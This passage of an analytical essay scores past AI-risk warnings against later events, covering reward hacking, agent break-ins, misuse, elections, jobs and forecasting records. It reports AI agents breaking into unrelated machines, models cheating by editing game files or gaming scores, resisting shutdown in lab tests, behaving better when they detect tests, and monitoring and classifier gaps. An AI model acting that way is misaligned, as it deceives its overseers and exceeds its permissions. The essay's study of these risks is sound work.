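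Still, Anthropic's testers had told their models to break into something. OpenAI's case fits Omohundro's warning better, because nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment, and by Amodei's account they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Omohundro's warning is partly confirmed. Agents have broken into machines they had no permission to access, but the evidence that they resist being switched off comes from laboratory tests, where clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

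### Gaming the reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has held up better. Its six authors included Amodei, then at Google, and John Schulman, who signed the July statement ten years later. The paper described five ways a learning system could do harm by accident. One was reward hacking, in which the system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The tomato-watering system that Thorstad discusses, which put a bucket over its head, showed much the same fault in a simple simulation.

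This warning had no date either, but the test is fairly clear. It would come true if systems that people use for real work cheated often enough to be a nuisance. In 2025 Palisade Research told several models to beat a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games, for instance by editing the file that recorded the position, and won that way in 6%. The same year METR found that o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at another.

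By December 2026 companies could compare AI models by how often they cheated. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security start-up Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even Astra would cheat on about 800 of 100,000 such tasks.

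The two strongest models cheated least, which is evidence against the common fear that the fault must get worse as models become more capable. But models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, as an earlier version of Astra often could. Gray Swan's figures can't separate this effect from a real improvement, and probably both explanations are partly true. Either way, the 2016 warning is confirmed. It was made when the examples were mostly games and thought experiments, and a decade later every leading developer has to deal with the fault.

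### Deliberate misuse

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected that over about the next five years AI would make existing attacks cheaper, allow new kinds, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. Their forecast would prove right if, by early 2023, attackers had used AI in real attacks to do work that used to need skilled people.

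Warnings about AI-enabled fraud and political fakes came true when expected. In 2019 criminals used a cloned voice of a chief executive to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company. In 2022 someone circulated a fake video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering. The video was crude and few people believed it, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites it as a notable incident.

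The warning was right that AI would be used for large-scale hacking, but the attacks came two or three years after the period it covered. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group very likely sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the break-in attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, so the human operators had to check them. In September 2026 the company said that it had blocked further attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The warning's predictions about physical attacks have been the least accurate. In one scenario, meant as an illustration, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry, and nobody has done anything like it.

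Nearly all the evidence about hacking comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches, and it benefits from looking vigilant, so its reports could understate or overstate the problem. Defenders may also gain as much from AI as attackers do. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that criminals and state-backed groups were actively using AI, but they could not say whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

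OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, by contrast, concerned one particular model. In February 2019 the company feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and abuse. By November, when it released the full version, it had seen no strong evidence of such misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the model in August, so anyone determined to get a model of that size could have done so, and the delay does not explain the absence of harm.

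OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was right, if early, about where the technology was going. By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,000 sites made largely by AI. OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, which is how people should give a warning on thin evidence. The mistake delayed the full model's release by nine months.

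### Elections and persuasion

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Billions of people were about to vote, and the Forum warned that AI-made fakes could disrupt the elections. To confirm this warning, researchers would have to find an election in which such fakes plausibly changed the result, or at least many votes.

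Reviews of the 2024 elections found AI fakes but little effect. In January thousands of voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. Biden won it, and the consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-made content that spread widely during the British, French and European elections, and saw no sign that they had changed any result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been easy to make without AI.

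Romania comes closest to an exception. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election and cited the improper use of AI among its reasons, but the evidence was mainly about coordinated accounts on TikTok. So the warning about 2024 failed, though researchers look for fakes that spread in public and would find it much harder to detect persuasion in private conversations with a chatbot.

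In October 2023, Altman said he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". His expectation about persuasion now looks right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from Oxford and the AI Security Institute, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

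*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a company secretly steering its users, but less so about the risk of an open campaign. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if it happened to tens of millions of people and carried over into votes, though the experiment doesn't show that it would. The International AI Safety Report describes real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not yet widespread.

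### Jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended this autumn. A fall in demand for radiologists would confirm the warning, because the advice makes no sense without one.

Demand for radiologists has risen. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, which uses a great deal of AI to read scans, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only the reading of images, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI has become very good at reading images, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, plan examinations and carry legal responsibility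 for the result. When scans become quicker to read, doctors also order more of them. Hinton's warning against training radiologists failed, and it could have done harm, since hospitals that followed it would now be even shorter of radiologists.

In May 2025 Amodei gave a much larger warning, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). The one-year mark passed without the predicted rise, but the five-year mark is May 2030, so the forecast is still pending.

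Signs of a smaller effect are easier to find. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The true number could be higher or lower, because some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and others prefer not to mention it. Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, finds that employment in the world's call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. But the Philippines, which has one of the largest call-centre industries, added about 60,000 contact-centre and back-office workers in 2025. At the end of that year, Bengio and colleagues saw no effect on overall employment, but some decline in demand for early-career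 workers in occupations such as writing.

### The scorecard

| Warning | What would confirm it | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2008: AI systems will resist shutdown and break into other machines | Systems doing so unprompted, to serve another goal | Break-ins in July 2026; resistance to shutdown in laboratory tests | Partly confirmed |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016: systems will game their rewards | Frequent cheating by systems in real use | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of Gray Swan's test runs, depending on the model | Confirmed |
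| Hinton, 2016: AI will outdo radiologists in five to ten years, so stop training them | Falling demand for radiologists by 2026 | Record numbers of training places | Failed |
| *Malicious Use*, 2018: AI will make attacks cheaper and better targeted within about five years | Real attacks by early 2023 | Fraud and fakes on time; large-scale hacking in 2025; the physical attacks have not come | Partly confirmed |
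| OpenAI, 2019: people may misuse GPT-2 to deceive on a large scale | Widespread misuse of that model | None that OpenAI could find | Failed |
| Altman, 2023: superhuman persuasion will come early, with strange outcomes | Better results than expert humans, then effects on society | Better than debate champions and canvassers in 2026; no large effects on society | Partly confirmed |
| World Economic Forum, 2024: false content, including AI fakes, could disrupt elections | A changed result | Few fakes, with no clear effect | Failed |
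| Amodei, 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | That rate by May 2030 | 4.0% in the United States in November 2026 | Pending |
| Turing, Wiener and many others: AI could end humanity or take permanent control | Only its earlier steps can be checked | No superintelligence yet | Untested |
| Mass-casualty biological attack with AI's help | An attack that AI made possible | Blocked attempts; no attack | Untested |
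| Lasting seizure of power with AI's help | Rulers whom nobody can remove because of AI | None | Untested |

In all three failed warnings, the ability arrived more or less as expected, but people did not use it as quickly or as harmfully as the warning assumed. Hospitals kept their radiologists, and propagandists found that old methods were good enough. The most accurate warnings, about reward hacking and break-ins, were about what the systems themselves would do, and did not depend on a profession or an electorate changing its habits.

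Three failures are too few to prove a rule, but they give some reason to expect that harms which need many people to adopt AI will come later than predicted. Mass job loss is one such harm, but the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Amodei fear would need only a small number of systems inside one company.

### The three that remain untested

The extinction warning remains untested because no one has yet built the superintelligence it is about. The dated forecasts of lesser events, from Coxon and Amodei, can be checked in 2027.

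The warning about biological weapons is closer to being tested. Past groups that tried to kill with germs mostly lacked skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin harmed nobody. The fear is that an AI model could give a smaller, poorer group the help Aum needed. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They add that it is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still prevents this.

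Since then Amodei has said that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. But according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. No attack has followed, which may mean that the remaining obstacles are large or that few people have tried.

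The warning that AI could enable a lasting seizure of power will take the longest to judge, because it would take decades to show that the seizure had lasted. Governments already use AI for surveillance. American prisons, for example, use it to monitor inmates' phone calls, and some of the misuse that Anthropic blocked in 2026 was surveillance. But that is far short of making a ruler impossible to remove. No government has yet replaced enough of its soldiers and officials with AI for anyone to know what the effect would be.

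### How far present evidence reaches

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest review of the evidence on AI risks. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated experts to advise on it, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most cited computer scientists. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from fake media, but the evidence for most of the large ones comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may produce rules that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

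The report qualified its judgement that systems were still too weak to escape human control, because models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. That judgement dates from the end of 2025, before the July incidents. Agents could then reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR uses a looser standard, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and on that measure the best public models went from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The report's judgement therefore needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it for today's systems.

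METR has done some of that checking for one company. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser forms of misalignment. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

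Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic in October that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low. They thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave much less credit than the company did to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

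Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their reason for rating the risk low matters more than the rating. Good alignment could keep the risk low as models improve, but a risk that is low because the models are weak will rise as they get stronger unless something else changes.

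A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November after METR had much fuller access to Anthropic's data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Do the small cases support the large claims?

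Grey and Segerie argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without any new kind of fault. Faults already visible in today's systems, such as gaming a goal or misleading people, could, they say, grow to a catastrophic scale as the systems become more capable and companies race to release them. They also argue that the abilities that make a model useful make it dangerous, since a system that writes better code can also write code to copy itself, and one that understands what people want can also manipulate them. On this view, the July break-ins are early examples of the same failures, at a stage when people can still repair the damage.

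The history of the warnings gives this view some support. Omohundro's work and *Concrete Problems* relied largely on theory about systems that did not yet exist, and some of their predictions have come true. When an argument correctly predicts several surprising things, people have more reason to trust what it predicts next.

Many specialists accept the small cases of AI misbehaviour but reject the dire warnings drawn from them. In September 2026 a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security told a Pittsburgh television station that the risk of AI going rogue was real but the dire warnings were misplaced, according to the headline of CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026). One way to defend that position is to point to what today's systems don't do. According to a list in the discussion of the forum post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, they generally admit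 their mistakes when asked directly, don't strategically cover them up, and don't pursue projects of their own, such as nudging unrelated conversations so that money flows to causes they favour. Other participants disputed parts of the list, one citing the recorded behaviour of an early version of Claude Mythos.

A model that cheats is in effect trying to get a good score on the task in front of it. To take over a company's computers so that people could never change the model, it would need an aim that lasted from one task to the next, and the patience to hide that aim. Evidence of cheating is therefore not automatically evidence of a lasting, hidden aim.

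The small cases are strong evidence for the large claim only if they would be unlikely were it false. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the claim that sufficiently capable AI systems would try to take control. Frequent cheating by today's models might be, say, 95% likely if the claim is true, but also 70% likely if it is false, because any system that learns from rewards will find loopholes. Seeing the cheating should then raise the estimate only to about 13%. An agent that concealed a lasting aim of its own over many tasks would be much stronger evidence, because it would be rare if the claim were false. If the chance of finding such an agent by now were 30% if the claim is true and 3% if it is false, finding one would raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%.

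By the same arithmetic, failing to find such an agent should lower the estimate a little, and on these figures it would cancel out the rise that came from the cheating. But the figures are only an illustration, and METR's findings bear on the most doubtful one, the chance that people would have found such an agent by now if the large claim were true. That chance is low if today's models are too weak to conceal a lasting aim, or if companies' monitoring would miss one, and in either case the failure to find such an agent is little reassurance.

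The OpenAI case is stronger evidence than ordinary cheating because, if the large claim were false, agents would be less likely to leave their test environment and attack unrelated targets without being told to. The evidence would be stronger still if agents did this with the guardrails on, or continued after their operators told them to stop. The small cases establish the first step of the argument about loss of control, that training can produce systems which knowingly do things their makers would have forbidden. Sceptics could fairly call that step speculative in 2016, but they no longer can. The later steps, that such systems would seek power because it is useful and that people would be unable to stop them, have gained only modest support.

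## What forecasters' records say about the warnings still untested

Experiments and incidents can't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, so people often turn to others' estimates, which range from far below 1% to 95%. Estimates that run to 2100 can't be checked yet, but many of the same people also forecast events a year or two away, and outsiders can check those forecasts. If the people with the best short-term records agreed about the danger, their view would deserve extra weight.

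Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to judging such risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Later that year, he and his colleagues ran a tournament in which they tried to work around these problems.

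### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 169 people. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each team read another team's written arguments. Participants could change their forecasts throughout, and could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

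The organisers could not pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so for questions about dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of argument. In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants again, and most of them kept their earlier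 forecasts.

Peter McCluskey, the investor who tested the Cassandra Coefficient on the Madoff fraud, took part as a superforecaster and was among the more worried. In an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, he says he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. The organisers spread the debate across 59 questions, but he would have preferred to argue about a few decisive ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

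There are reasons to discount the experts' figure too. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may well have been those who already considered extinction a pressing subject.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction, 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts. The score measures how well someone guesses what other people think, not how accurate their forecasts are, so a high score isn't a good reason to believe the lower numbers. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's thinking. The top fifth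 of AI experts was only five people.

All of these estimates may also depend heavily on how the question was asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of the chance of extinction by a factor of about a million. A researcher at the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought tournament participants would be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but the organisers had not tested it.

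Despite their disagreement, both groups thought the warning about AI was neglected, including the group that put the chance of extinction by AI at less than half of 1%. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the main dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. A 50% forecast would have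 scored 0.25.

Forecasters do best under this rule by giving their honest opinion. If an event really has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Saying 0% worsens the expected score to 0.10, and saying 30% worsens it to 0.13. Judging a forecaster fairly takes many questions, because an event correctly given a 2.3% chance will still happen about once in 43 times.

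By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. On the three questions about AI benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, AI did better than most participants had expected. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Across these questions and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

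Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, perhaps partly because the experts did worse on green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' better results might therefore reflect insight or a specialist's usual optimism about the speed of their own field, and four AI results are too few to tell which.

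Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend. Past trends have therefore been at least as good a guide to the speed of AI progress as expert opinion, but there is no such trend to extend for extinction.

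The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlation was close to zero for every risk, so neither the more worried nor the less worried forecasters can claim the better record. Skill may still matter, because the accuracy measure mixed hydrogen prices with AI benchmarks, and a modest link could easily go undetected with only 38 questions.

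Even in 2100, scoring the forecasts would hardly settle the matter. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009. The gap between the two groups' scores on the Olympiad question alone was more than 130 times as large.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's experts have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 they predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant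 solving five of 15 problems, so the figure is noisy, but the error was still large.

The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts expected AI to reach tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

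On 20 November METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-hour horizon in May would reach eight hours by about October 2026. The date is rough because METR's doubling time is for 50% success, not 80%, and METR has moved to harder tasks, but 2030 still looks several years too late.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040. The superforecasters, who had been less accurate in 2022, moved about twice as far. Forecasts for human-level AI still differ by decades. The median expert on the panel thinks it is 80% likely to arrive this century and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The panel counts AI as human-level only if it outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times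 the cost of human labour.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before an invitation-only conference. Their median estimate of when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial steps sooner. On 10 November, everyone who worked on its latest update said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Before that, the member who expected it soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

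The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI progressed up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The table compares these forecasts with the older ones.

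| Who forecast, and when | Event by 2100 | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% |
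| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future, from any cause | 25% |

The safety leaders' 25% is the least comparable figure. It covers every cause, not only AI, and includes outcomes in which people survive but are no longer in charge. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely. The group was also selected for concern, because someone who thought the risk negligible would rarely build a career on it or be invited. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so even people who work in the same field and often spend time together disagree widely.

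Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

### From speed to danger

People who warned that AI would advance quickly have mostly been proved right, but this is weak evidence that they are right about the danger, because the worried and unworried participants in the tournament mostly didn't disagree about speed. The most and least worried gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the results on those questions can't count in favour of either group.

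Superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do once it existed. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, supposing that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and now said 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. Assuming that powerful AI arrives thus narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold. The follow-up did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, which may have raised both numbers a little.

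Someone can be right about how fast AI will progress and still be wrong about how dangerous it will be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for loss of control, and only one of its steps, in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, is about speed. Fast progress makes that step more plausible, but it is almost no evidence of whether the AI would seek power or resist correction.

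Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows that a forecaster can be right about AI technology and mostly wrong about its effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, published a year-by-year account of what AI would be like up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They add that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, and that he conceded this when he debated one of them. The failed warnings about radiologists and elections went wrong in the same way.

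Still, both optimists and pessimists on the expert panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. The median expert judged a catastrophe five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so someone who trusts the panel and now expects rapid progress should move their estimate towards 10%. But the fivefold increase is itself an opinion about AI's effects, and nobody yet has a track record on that kind of judgement.

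### The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the strongest case against the view that fast progress must mean great danger, because its argument doesn't depend on progress slowing down. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of AI methods, the building of useful products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and training around it. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars, which learn by a similar loop, took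 more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of what an organisation knows is also not written down, and new medicines need trials on people. Better methods do not remove these limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI research sped up without bound.

Their case about loss of control depends on the difference between capability and power. An extremely capable system can still do little harm if nobody gives it access to money, networks or machinery. They are pessimistic about making an arbitrarily capable system share human aims, but optimistic about limiting what it can touch. Familiar tools from other kinds of engineering include giving each program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and making its actions reversible. They expect companies to use these tools because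 unreliable AI is bad business. Among self-driving car firms, for instance, the cautious Waymo prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They leave out military AI, a large omission because much of the fear concerns a race between states.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when there is a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it also means that news about capabilities can hardly be evidence against their view.

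By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, a subject the 2025 essay treated briefly. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still hold that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's very fast improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They accept that slowing AI can provide useful time, but they want much more effort put into resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, which they consider the most neglected defence.

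The July break-ins count partly against this view. The 2025 essay places the risks mainly in the deployment of AI, but the break-ins happened while companies were still testing their models, and the victims had not adopted them. However, Anthropic's models reached the internet through a faulty set-up, the sort of error that ordinary security engineering is meant to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first has not failed, but it looks less secure now that AI has caught up with professional forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, compares ten professionals with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical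 tie, down from 20 in spring 2025. The second prediction holds for now, because in the experiments where AI out-persuaded canvassers, both were asking for charitable donations, which few donors would consider against their interests.

### The reply from those who expect self-improvement

The fullest response to the 2025 essay is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whatever cautious hospitals and courts do. AI tools for predicting sepsis have spread slowly, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. A chatbot needs no training course or installation because people can simply talk to it.

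On this view, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own model for research without a regulator's permission, and its staff are already expert users. Electric factories and medical trials are therefore the wrong comparison for the crucial step, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The resulting system would have to deal with the slow outside world only afterwards, when it might be able to get round the obstacles.

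The AI Futures Project also disputes that learning from experience must be slow. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed show only that past AI made poor use of its data. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of research will be gradual, but compares its forecast to the face of Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

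The point about AI companies is strong, and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic fits it. The evidence about doctors is weaker, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides on the treatment, and Narayanan and Kapoor care about who has control. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that superintelligence would remove the remaining obstacles. It may be true, but no observation of today's systems supports it directly, and the argument that fast research leads to catastrophe depends heavily on it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of the 2025 essay, still says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

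### Observations that would separate the two views

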